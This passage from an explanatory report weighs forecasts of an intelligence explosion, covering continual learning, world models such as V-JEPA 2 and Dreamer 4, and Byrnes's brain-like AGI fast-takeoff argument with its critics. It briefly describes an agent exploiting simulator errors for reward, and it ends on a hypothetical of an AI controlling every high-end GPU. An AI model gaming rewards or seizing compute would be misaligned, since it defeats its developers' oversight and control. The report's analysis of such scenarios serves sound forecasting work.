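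Even if Byrnes is right about imitation, laboratories have other options, such as SEAL, which trains an LLM by imitation first and then changes its weights with a separate program. Byrnes says his post doesn't rule out such a system, because the continual learning would come from the program. He also believes, more strongly, that a closed group of LLMs can't invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights. Self-play systems decline after a few rounds, which fits this view. The Navier–Stokes proof, which came six months after his post, is only weak evidence against it, since mathematicians have learned little from the proof so far.

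### Whether developers can add it gradually

Some people expect continual learning to be an ordinary engineering improvement. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that recent research may have brought lasting weight updates closer than most people assume. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a reinforcement-learning pioneer, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and cites a method he helped develop.

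The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel, also sees the difference between LLMs and people as one of degree. People notice when something went well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning can do the same. AI currently learns less from each example than people do and is worse at judging its own work, but it is improving at both. Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it learns on the job as efficiently as the best people, partly because it can practise far more than they can. He adds that if efficient learning needs a lot of compute, the sudden rise to superintelligence that Patel describes might take longer.

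One author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, described a possible transition in another reply. Developers would add fine-tuning runs every week and eventually every day, using more and more data from real work, and later replace this clumsy method with a better one. Patel similarly expects a "broken early version" first. In June 2025, he put even odds on AI learning on the job as well as a person by 2032, and in December he wrote that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He expects competitors to copy each advance, so the first laboratory with a working version would probably not pull far ahead.

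These forecasts differ most on whether AI could invent continual learning itself. According to one reply to Patel's December essay, if people would need another 5 to 15 years to solve the problem, AI that wrote all the code and analysed experiments well could reduce this to between one and three years, assuming it made research five times faster. Patel finds it implausible that AI without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that has occupied researchers for decades. He also points out that laboratories are paying to teach models particular programs such as Excel, which would make little sense if they expected models to learn on the job soon. But he acknowledges that teaching a common skill once can be more efficient than having thousands of copies learn it separately.

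Patel's objection isn't decisive, because researchers can improve a learning algorithm through many experiments without learning the way a child does themselves. The fivefold speed-up is harder to assume. It exceeds Anthropic staff's estimate of how much Claude helps them, and that estimate is probably too high.

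## World models and agents that learn from experience

Continual learning would let an LLM add experience to what it has learned from text. Two research programmes would instead make experience the main source of learning. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton want AI agents to learn from the results of their own actions. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants AI to learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video. Both kinds of data could keep growing after developers had used up human text. But physical experience takes time to gather, and a system that has learned only to see and move can't write the code to train an AI.

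### Learning from the results of actions

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that developers have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon will. They expect synthetic data from a fixed procedure to help only briefly, because the system will outgrow the procedure. But an agent's own experience can become more informative as the agent improves, which happened with the games AlphaZero played against itself.

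The agents they propose would differ from chatbots in four ways:

- They would keep learning for months or years.
- They would act through computer programs, sensors and machines as well as conversation.
- Their rewards would come from measured results, where chatbots often learn from people's opinions of their answers.
- They would plan by predicting the effects of their actions, and wouldn't have to reason in human language.

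The change in rewards matters most for research. If experts rate the experiments an AI proposes, the AI learns to propose experiments that experts like, and it gets no reward for ideas they wrongly dismiss. Silver and Sutton propose running the experiment and basing the reward on the result. People would still choose the goals. A user might ask to become fitter, and a second network would turn this into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user disliked the outcome, the network would adjust the reward.

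They also warn that an AI trained only on human thought inherits human mistakes. An AI trained on the physics of 300 years ago would have reasoned in Newton's terms and needed experiments to get beyond them. An LLM trained on the AI papers of 2020 would probably have repeated Kaplan and colleagues' mistaken advice about model size until further experiments corrected it.

Silver and Sutton say that an agent trained on human judgements can't go beyond existing human knowledge. But LLMs no longer learn only from human text and ratings, and Silver and Sutton count some newer LLM training as learning from experience. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more. By that standard, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is an early form of what they propose. Their disagreement with the LLM laboratories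 is therefore mostly about how far an agent should depend on human data.

### Why LeCun wants to start with the physical world

LeCun is more concerned with what text leaves out. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he argues that LLMs predict likely words without knowing facts about the world and keep no lasting memory of new experience. He thinks intelligence starts with action rather than words. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build world models because he considers LLMs a dead end.

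A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what happens next, given an action. In 2022 LeCun proposed training one with a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a simplified description of a scene and ignores unpredictable details.

Even if LeCun is right about LLMs, that might not make much difference to an intelligence explosion. He accepts that LLMs are becoming very good at writing code, and an AI that couldn't load a dishwasher might still discover a better learning rule. His criticism would matter a great deal if choosing good experiments required an understanding that text can't provide. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian report on an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, lists world modelling among the weaknesses of current models and reports no agreement among researchers on whether existing architectures can overcome it.

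### Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to lead Ineffable Intelligence in London. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* quotes an interview in which he compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and self-taught systems to a renewable source. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that his stated aim is an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Some of his former DeepMind colleagues still expect much more progress from LLMs.

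Ineffable raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as Europe's largest seed investment. In June, Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). In September it confirmed six senior hires but declined to say more. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, was first author on the DiscoRL paper and will run the company's reinforcement learning. Ineffable may therefore look for new learning rules as well as new sources of experience.

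LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is based in Paris. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and plans to start with fundamental research and release open-source code. The company gave no date for its first world model. Its chief research officer, Pascale Fung, argued at a conference in July that JEPA has a structural advantage over models that generate images, according to Leiphone's *AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. But TechCrunch found in September that AMI Labs and similar companies were disclosing little about their work, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

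Most of these announcements concern money, staff and plans. The most detailed public results still seem to come from two 2025 systems, V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4. *World Models*, a survey from June 2026, relies on V-JEPA 2's original figures to show what JEPA can do.

### How V-JEPA 2 learns and plans

AlphaZero could use the exact rules of chess to look ahead. Nobody can write down equally simple rules for a kitchen, so a world model has to learn them from recordings. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained one at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. Training repeats these steps:

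1. A program hides parts of a short clip.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible parts into lists of numbers, called a representation.
3. A second network, the predictor, guesses the representation of the hidden parts.
4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error in this guess.

For each hidden part, the error is

error = | predicted representation − representation from the full clip |

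A model that generates video has to draw every leaf on a tree, even though nobody can predict how each leaf will move. V-JEPA 2's representation can omit the leaves and keep the path of a moving object. But the encoder could also give every clip the same representation, which would make prediction perfect but useless. To prevent this, a slowly changing copy of the encoder produces the representation of the full clip.

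After this stage, the model can fill in missing parts of a video, but it can't predict what a robot's movements will do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a human-controlled robot arm. The recordings included the arm's position but not the operator's goal or whether the operator achieved it. The predictor learned how each movement would change the representation of the scene.

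To use the model, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner then looks for movements that minimise

distance = | predicted representation after the movement − representation of the goal picture |

The planner starts with 800 random movements, keeps those with the smallest distance, and tries new ones close to them. After ten rounds, the robot makes the chosen movement. The camera then takes another picture and the planner starts again.

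Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that didn't appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learned to imitate more than a million recorded robot movements and then trained further on the robot recordings V-JEPA 2 used. Each figure below is the average of 20 trials:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a target | 100% | 100% |
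| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

The robot did this using only 62 hours of robot data, without practising in either laboratory. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied two intermediate pictures, one of which showed the robot holding the object, which may explain why the scores are higher than for grasping alone. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. Planning further ahead remains difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

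The video stage was much less efficient. Its million hours of video would take about 114 years to watch without a break. A four-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has had about 17,500 hours of visual experience, less than a fiftieth as much, and can do far more. Learning from observation doesn't by itself make a system as sample-efficient as a child.

### Dreamer 4 and practice in a simulated game

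V-JEPA 2 uses its world model to choose each movement. Dreamer 4 uses its world model to train an agent, which can practise there instead of in the real environment. At Google DeepMind, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap tested this in Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make tools (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). Players have to make a series of better and better tools, ending with an iron pickaxe, before they can get a diamond. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get one.

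Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players and never played the real game during training. It first learned to predict the next image from earlier images and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete a task. Finally, it practised inside its simulation of the game, where reinforcement learning made successful behaviour more likely. The simulated sequences were much shorter than a full search for diamonds, so it also learned to estimate the reward that would come later.

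In 1,000 one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. It found diamonds in 0.7% of games. No earlier agent had found diamonds after learning only from recordings. An OpenAI agent that had learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube gameplay made sticks in 53% of games and rarely got further.

Dreamer 4 had more guidance than recorded play alone. The recordings included labels for events, such as obtaining an item, and these labels supplied the rewards. During the tests, the agent received instructions for each task in a fixed order, so it didn't have to work out which tasks lead to a diamond. Dreamer 4's predecessor learned without human recordings by playing the actual game. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every agent trained this way found diamonds within 100 million steps, which would take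 about 58 days at the game's normal 20 steps a second. Learning through actual play is practical in a game, but robots can break things while they learn, so training from recordings matters more for them.

The model didn't need a record of the player's actions for most of the recordings. When Hafner and colleagues kept the keyboard and mouse data for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model still achieved 85% of the benefit of having it for all of them, on one measure of how well it predicted the effects of actions. It also applied what it had learned about actions to two regions of the game that it had seen only in video without this data. A future model might therefore learn mostly from ordinary web video. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that there is more of this video than text, but the supply is still finite, whereas new experience has no fixed limit.

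### What happens when the simulator is wrong

To test Dreamer 4's simulator, a person tried 16 tasks in it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier simulator. But the simulator uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and objects the player is carrying sometimes change.

An agent can learn to exploit such errors. Suppose the simulator sometimes adds a diamond to the scene when the player looks away and back. An agent that practised in the simulator might learn to keep looking away and back, which would earn it many diamonds there but none in the real game.

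A planner has the same problem even when the errors are random. Suppose every plan is worth 50 points, and the simulator's estimates are right on average but have a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 points. The best-looking of 100 plans will score about 75, and the best-looking of 10,000 about 89, though both are still worth 50. Real plans differ in value, so searching through more of them does help, but part of the apparent gain comes from choosing plans that the simulator overrates.

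Dreamer 4 reduces this problem with a penalty for moving too far from the players' recorded behaviour. Its simulator also learned from ordinary play, because training it mainly on successful clips would have made its predictions too optimistic. The penalty makes the agent safer to train but discourages strategies that no player tried, so human behaviour limits the agent much as human text can limit an LLM.

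The alternative is to keep checking the simulator against reality. V-JEPA 2 does this in a small way when it takes a new picture after each movement, although its weights don't change. Silver and Sutton want the world model itself to keep learning from its mistakes. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator. If they are right, each round of improvement will need some real experience.

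### The limit set by real time

Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug still needs real-world trials, however quickly AI designs it. They suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI's self-improvement.

Suppose a round of improvement takes 100 days, of which 10 have to happen in the physical world. If everything else becomes s times as fast, the whole round becomes

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

times as fast:

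| Speed-up of everything else | Length of the round | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | 1 |
| 2-fold | 55 days | 1.8 |
| 10-fold | 19 days | 5.3 |
| 100-fold | 10.9 days | 9.2 |
| Unlimited | 10 days | 10 |

The first tenfold speed-up saves 81 days, and any further speed-up can save at most nine more. To go beyond a tenfold gain overall, developers would have to shorten the physical part. A simulator that replaced nine of the ten physical days would raise the limit to 100-fold, but only if its errors didn't spoil the results.

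Another option is to use more robots, since a thousand robots could collect a thousand hours of grasping attempts in an hour. But someone has to build the robots first, and adding robots doesn't shorten a month-long durability test, so such tests would set a minimum generation time.

Current systems haven't reached this limit. V-JEPA 2 needs 16 seconds of computation for each movement, so an 18-step pick-and-place attempt takes nearly five minutes, and the arm spends most of that time waiting. Cosmos, a world model that generates video, took four minutes per movement on the same graphics card. V-JEPA 2 evaluated ten times as many possible movements in a fifteenth of the time, making it about 150 times faster per movement evaluated. Better software can therefore still speed up physical experiments considerably.

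A learned simulator also isn't always faster than what it simulates. Dreamer 4 produces 21 images a second on one high-end chip, barely faster than Minecraft itself, which runs at 20. It saves time only because a laboratory can run many copies at once, and each copy needs a chip. Training the models took between 256 and 1,024 of Google's TPU chips, so it isn't obvious that experiments in this paradigm need little compute.

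### When such a system could do AI research

V-JEPA 2's planner outputs movements, and Dreamer 4 outputs mouse and keyboard actions. Neither can read a paper, prove a theorem or design a training run. If developers improved such systems without adding text, the systems would probably become useful in warehouses and factories long before they could do AI research, whereas LLMs are acquiring research skills before physical ones.

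A system that learns from experience could learn to read, but it would then depend on human text. Otherwise it would have to reinvent mathematics and programming by trial and error, without the useful early feedback that a beginner gets from self-play in Go. It would therefore learn to do research late, which would delay an explosion in which world models improved themselves. In the meantime, however, LLMs could do research on world models.

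Developers could also combine world models with LLMs. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to an LLM and trained the combination to answer questions about videos. The combined model scored 84% on the PerceptionTest benchmark, a record for models with about 8 billion weights. The robot planner wasn't part of this system and still needed its goals as pictures. The researchers leave planning from ordinary-language instructions to future work.

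A system that combined an LLM with a world model could do AI research as soon as its LLM could, so adding the world model wouldn't much change when an intelligence explosion started. The world model would mainly add physical skills, which could help AI build chips or run laboratory equipment. Those skills would matter for increasing the supply of compute during an explosion, but much less for improving software on existing chips.

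Better understanding of the physical world might also improve an LLM's reasoning, as LeCun's argument implies, but neither the V-JEPA 2 nor the Dreamer 4 experiments tested this on research tasks. The Dreamer 4 experiments do show that pretraining on text and images can help an agent act in a simulated world. An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained this way, played Minecraft better than similar agents trained from scratch. But it made an iron pickaxe in only 11% of games, compared with 29% for Dreamer 4, so general knowledge helped less than learning how the game behaves.

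### Experience of software

An agent without a body can also learn from experience. Silver and Sutton discuss agents that run code and observe what happens, and they list error rates and efficiency as possible rewards. For an automated AI researcher, the actions would be changes to a training program, and the rewards would come from the trained model's performance. The natural brake applies only to progress that depends on physical experience, so it would hardly affect this work.

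Even with no robot involved, the 100-day round still can't become more than ten times as fast if 10 of those days go to a training run that nobody can shorten. But better algorithms or smaller test models might shorten a training run, whereas no algorithm can speed up a durability test.

A model that learned to predict the results of experiments could serve as a world model here, letting an agent consider thousands of ideas before running any real experiments. The agent would then tend to choose ideas that the predictor overrated, as a planner does in a flawed simulator, and real experiments would have to catch the mistakes. The predictor would also be least reliable for the ideas most likely to change the paradigm, because they would be unlike any it had trained on. It could still save a great deal of compute by ruling out poor variations of familiar methods.

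An agent that learned about software in this way would almost certainly start from an LLM, because it would have to write working code before it could get any useful experience. Silver and Sutton's programme would then affect an intelligence explosion mainly by extending what LLMs can learn after pretraining. A system that learned without human text from the start might eventually become more capable, but nobody has shown how it would learn to do research.

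## Brain-like AI and the argument for an explosion with little compute

An AI that learned without human text would probably learn to do research late. Steven Byrnes expects this too, and in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025, with a note added in July 2026) he argues that the delay would make such an AI look unimpressive until it was almost superintelligent. He thinks a small group could build it with a few chips, and that everyone else would get little or no warning.

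Byrnes calls this AI brain-like AGI, an artificial general intelligence built on learning algorithms like those of the human brain. His test of general intelligence is whether an AI can found a company and raise its revenue to $1 billion a year without help from any other kind of mind, as groups of people can. He says that no existing AI comes close to doing this, and he expects that LLMs never will, whatever developers add to them. He doesn't defend this expectation in the post, so a reader could accept his reasoning about brain-like AI and still think that LLMs will reach general intelligence first.

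### The argument in five steps

1. The human brain proves that a powerful undiscovered learning algorithm exists. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units with a similar layered structure. Byrnes regards it as a single learning algorithm that starts out almost blank. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how it works, but no simulation based on them can do what the cortex does.
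2. This algorithm needs very little compute. Byrnes guesses that one gaming GPU could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could even train it from scratch.
3. Once the new kind of AI does anything that seems impressive, superintelligence is only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.
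4. In calendar time, this takes between zero and two years.
5. The takeoff, meaning the rise to superintelligence, would therefore be sharp even without recursive self-improvement. AI might help with the last part of the research, but that would only shorten an already short period.

### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a simple formula for the speed of a takeoff in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

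rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. The formula has no units, but the growth equation used for LLMs has the same form. Dividing both sides of that equation by A, software efficiency, gives

growth rate of A = L^λ / (A^β / δ)

The numerator is research labour, adjusted for duplicated effort. The denominator grows as ideas get harder to find.

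Takeoff can be fast because optimisation power grows quickly or because recalcitrance is low. In the scenario *AI 2027*, recalcitrance is high and rising, but optimisation power rises faster because AI does more and more of the research. By Byrnes's account, that scenario requires millions of person-years of research to make progress that he thinks would take 30 or fewer. Doing three million person-years of research in one year would take an automated workforce equal to three million people, whereas a team of fifteen could do 30 person-years in two years.

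Yudkowsky also relied on rising optimisation power in his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which is about how much a mind gains by using its own thinking to improve itself. As Byrnes reads the paper, Yudkowsky considered human brains very inefficient and human institutions even worse, so AI would become far better than people at AI research and improve itself rapidly. Byrnes thinks the important event would come earlier, when AI gains a general ability to figure things out. He argues that an AI would need this ability to become that good at AI research, and that it would make the AI just as good at everything else. Further self-improvement might follow, but he doubts it would matter much by then.

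A fall in recalcitrance can produce a sudden jump in capability without any feedback loop, so the takeoff Byrnes describes isn't itself an intelligence explosion, but it would supply a very capable research workforce that could start one. Low recalcitrance before superintelligence doesn't imply low recalcitrance after it, so how far and how fast that workforce could improve AI is a separate question.

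### Whether the brain hides a better algorithm

Byrnes points out that the brain's design has to fit into a fairly small genome and that evolution had little time to change it after the human and chimpanzee lines split. People with that same design later developed science, computers and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can invent one together, as they did with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas an LLM trained without any language wouldn't start to produce grammatical sentences.

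This shows that some physical system can learn in a way that LLMs don't. It's weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple or would run well on a computer chip, and it doesn't show that the cortex is the part that today's AI lacks. One reply to *Foom & Doom 1* cites Beren Millidge, who has a background in neuroscience and thinks that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. Another commenter, who has modelled the basal ganglia (deeper structures involved in choosing actions), suspects that the cortex builds a predictive model of the world, roughly as a transformer does. On that view, developers could add the missing parts to an LLM without a new paradigm. Byrnes replies that the other parts of the brain are either useless to an LLM or already familiar to LLM developers.

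Commenters also disagree about why newer architectures such as Mamba and xLSTM match transformers but don't clearly beat them. One infers that all these architectures share a limit and that most gains come from scale. Another replies that the limit may come from the approach they share. The second reading seems at least as plausible, because these networks all learn by predicting the same kind of human text. Their similar performance is only weak evidence about how a system that learns from something else would perform.

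Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raises the more general objection that if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, somebody should have found it by now, because the potential profits are so large. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely appear suddenly, years after they first became possible, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction.

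Byrnes's example of the Riemann hypothesis is a closer parallel than suitcase wheels, which no industry was spending billions of dollars to discover. This mathematical conjecture remains unproven despite a $1 million prize, so a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick solution. A proof that takes a century to find might still turn out to be short. But half a proof has little value, while a learning algorithm might be useful before it is finished. If it were, companies would notice it, invest in it and improve it in public view, and the rise would be more gradual than Byrnes expects.

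### What a lifetime of learning costs

Byrnes expects brain-like AI to need a thousandth of the compute used to train LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth of that would be 2 × 10^22 FLOP. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten of Nvidia's H100 chips rather than a gaming GPU. If each chip did 10^15 calculations a second, training would take 23 days. This fits his estimate that an AI could go from "birth" to adult ability in a couple of weeks.

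He bases the thousandfold reduction on his views about which computations the brain performs, and defends it elsewhere. In the post he only points out that different learning algorithms, such as LSTMs and transformers, have different compute curves. This is true, but it doesn't show how much the next algorithm's curve will differ from today's.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* gives a higher figure. A human lifetime of learning might take roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost about $200,000 at the time and should cost about $30,000 five years later. The figure makes LLM budgets look enormous. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would pay for

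5 × 10^26 / 3 × 10^23 ≈ 1,700 lifetimes

At the same price per FLOP, that run would cost about $330 million. With that money, a laboratory could train one very large model or try 1,700 different learning algorithms, each with as much computation as a person's brain does while growing up. LLM researchers can't test ideas at full scale nearly as often.

But the lifetime figure is very uncertain. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on neuroscience, deep learning and GPU programming, puts it between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). He estimates that the brain's synapses, the connections between its neurons, perform around 10^14 operations a second. Only a small share of the possible connections exist, and GPUs are inefficient at skipping the missing ones, so the equivalent in ordinary chip arithmetic might be 10^16 operations a second. The range comes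 from multiplying these two rates by 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds.

Cannell then raises the range to between 10^24 and 10^26 for training on real GPUs, mainly because of memory access. In the brain, the synapse that stores a value also computes with it, whereas a GPU has to fetch the value from memory first. If a lifetime involves 10^23 memory operations and a GPU can do 10^12 a second, one GPU needs 10^11 seconds. It could do 10^26 calculations in that time, but it would spend most of it waiting for data.

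The table shows what each estimate would mean, at the commenter's price and with ten chips running at full speed:

| Estimate | FLOP for one lifetime | Cost | Time on ten chips | Lifetimes from 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 2 × 10^22 | $13,000 | 23 days | 25,000 |
| Commenter | 3 × 10^23 | $200,000 | about a year | 1,700 |
| Cannell, low | 10^24 | $670,000 | about 3 years | 500 |
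| Cannell, high | 10^26 | $67 million | about 320 years | 5 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 5,000, and much of Byrnes's scenario depends on which is right. Cannell also estimates the brain's storage at about 10 terabytes. A high-end GPU held about 100 gigabytes, so by this estimate it would take 100 of them to hold one brain's knowledge. Byrnes has to assume that an AI could do the same job as a brain with far less storage or arithmetic than Cannell's count of synapses suggests.

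All these figures are for the compute needed to run a lifetime of learning once somebody has the right algorithm. Evolution tested an enormous number of animals before it produced the human brain, and commenters disagree about how much of that search researchers would have to repeat. One argues that evolution was extremely inefficient, so the size of its search isn't a good guide. Another replies that evolution also drew on far more data than any one lifetime contains. Compute for a single lifetime probably isn't what has held researchers back recently, since GPT-4's training run alone used enough compute for about 67 lifetimes, by the commenter's estimate.

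### Whether the brain is near the limit

Cannell wrote his post two years before Byrnes's to argue against Yudkowsky, but it also bears on Byrnes's first two steps. He argues that a young field of engineering has many easy improvements, but its designs later approach a frontier where improving one quality means giving up another. Programmers reached that frontier within a few years for each new games console, and a modern game engine will never run on a 1970s Atari. Evolution has experimented with neural circuits for hundreds of millions of years and found similar solutions in separate lineages. Cannell says AI researchers have now rediscovered the same solutions, so a sudden improvement of many orders of magnitude is unlikely.

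Yudkowsky argued that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows at its temperature. Cannell answers that this limit applies to reversible computers, which save energy by not erasing information. Such machines would probably have to be much larger, slower or less reliable. He thinks a millionfold energy saving would leave ordinary computers with too little energy per operation to work reliably.

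Even if Cannell is right about the hardware, Byrnes's argument only requires AI to learn about as efficiently as the brain and to have advantages that no brain has. He lists more neurons, higher speed, stronger curiosity, fast communication, and copies that can merge what each has learned. Most of these require more chips or better use of them, not an algorithm better than the brain's. The list also suggests that the upper limit on AI's abilities is well above human level.

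The main disagreement is over whether researchers already have the brain's algorithm, and some of Cannell's own evidence suggests they don't. He observes that AlphaZero and other large deep-learning systems learn no more from each experience than the brain does, and that they reach higher ability by training on vastly more data. If the brain learns more from each example, it may well use a method that researchers haven't found yet. This supports the first step of Byrnes's argument but doesn't show how much compute the method would need.

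### From the first impressive result to superintelligence

Step 3 makes the largest difference to the feedback loop. Byrnes argues that LLMs become useful early because they imitate human text, but are then hard to improve far beyond what people know. In his view, a brain-like AI would not have this head start. Anything that kept it from superintelligence would probably also keep it from using language or doing original intellectual work, so by the time it could do those things, most of the work of reaching superintelligence would be done. He compares this to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled player and very little more to make superhuman.

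Byrnes's estimate depends partly on his starting point, because he counts the 0 to 30 person-years from when the new AI does something that LLMs can't. Every improvement in LLMs moves that point closer to superintelligence, which leaves less research to do after it even if the total stays the same. Byrnes says that reaching the starting point takes a great deal of work. His estimate is therefore compatible with decades of research on weaker versions, although he expects few people outside a niche field to take those versions seriously.

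One commenter asks why research should suddenly get easier at this point. If the brain relies on 20 separate innovations, researchers might have a slow or expensive general intelligence after finding a few, and still face years of work on the rest. Evolution proceeds by small steps, each of which had to be useful when it appeared, so a brain with only some of the innovations should work to some extent.

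Another commenter replies that people copying a finished brain might find the parts in a different order. Engineers developed the steam engine from simpler machines that all worked, but someone who copied a modern engine piece by piece might have nothing that ran until they added the last piece. Byrnes adds that once researchers understand the brain in outline, some 100,000 neuroscience papers would help them fill in the details. These replies show how a jump could happen, but not that one is likely. Most of those papers also come from researchers who lacked the theory and so may not have measured what it requires.

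In his first comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt doubts that an algorithm with a simple core would take little research to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, even though years of research went into them. He also expects developers to combine brain-like algorithms with imitation of humans. They could train an early, weak version on the best human data, using 10^26 FLOP. It would then become useful sooner and at a lower level of capability, so progress would look smoother.

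Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way of learning. Training an LLM on a sentence in some context makes it more likely to write that sentence in the same context. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. A mechanism that made her repeat Bob automatically would make it harder for her to learn. Predicting what Bob would say does help her, but Byrnes distinguishes prediction from imitation.

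Greenblatt replies that the name doesn't matter as long as human data helps the system improve gradually. His argument seems stronger. Byrnes's example shows that automatic copying would be a bad way for a person to learn, but developers could use human data in many other ways, and they would have strong commercial reasons to try. If even one of these uses worked, the new AI would be useful before it was superintelligent.

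Byrnes also compares LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and brain-like AI to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that this comparison implies a different scenario, in which LLMs automate a substantial part of human work before the new paradigm overtakes them, because the older Go programs were already fairly strong. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world that AI had already changed a great deal.

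### What could slow the rise

Christiano's other objection is that developers needn't wait for human-level AI to exploit the advantages Byrnes lists, such as using more chips, running the AI faster or making copies. They could do this earlier to make up for a weaker algorithm's faults, and would have used up much of the benefit by the time the AI reached human level. Byrnes replies that this can't be true of every ingredient. For progress to be slow, something would have to hold the AI back for years when it was already doing impressive things, and he can't think what that would be.

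Greenblatt suggests that the first AI to match top experts might need a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime, and that making it as efficient as the brain would take a long series of improvements. If a human lifetime takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the first version would need 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP could train it once. Only a group with a very large cluster could build it. Greenblatt expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

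The thousandfold improvement equals about ten halvings of the compute needed. If each halving took eight months, as in one estimate for LLMs, the improvement would take almost seven years. Automated research could shorten that considerably.

Byrnes responds to this kind of calculation in an addition of July 2026. Citing his *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he says that the long series of efficiency gains in LLMs is partly an illusion, and that the real gains come from LLMs' dependence on data and compute, which brain-like AI wouldn't share. This is a fair reason not to apply the eight-month figure to a different paradigm. But it only removes one piece of evidence for slow improvement, and doesn't show that improvement would be fast.

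AI might also take time to cross the range of human skill. Greenblatt measures this range in standard deviations, a unit of how widely people differ in skill. He estimates that ten times as much compute moved AlphaZero up by two to four standard deviations among human Go players. Going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one is a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations, which he thinks would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI systems that match top human experts, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a gain of 5.5 would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

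Brain-like AI might improve much faster. Greenblatt guesses that a brain ten times as large, once properly adapted, would score about four standard deviations higher on IQ. If ten times as much compute brought the same improvement, the gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take about 24 times as much compute as a human lifetime, or 7 × 10^24 FLOP if a lifetime takes 3 × 10^23. A single LLM run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP uses about 70 times that amount. Greenblatt can therefore imagine AI passing through the human range in months or perhaps weeks, although he considers this unlikely.

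### The chips that already exist

If a new paradigm arrived when the world was already full of AI chips, companies could use it widely without building new factories first. In the growth model's formula for research labour, L = C × A, they would already have built up C for LLMs, so an algorithm with a much higher A could produce an enormous workforce almost immediately. Byrnes expects there to be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, if each needs one chip.

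Cannell uses the same stock to set a limit. When he wrote, he put the world's supply of high-end GPUs at under a million, able to perform about 10^26 FLOP a day between them. He assumes that each new level of capability takes ten times as much training compute as the last. Suppose an AI somehow controlled every one of these GPUs:

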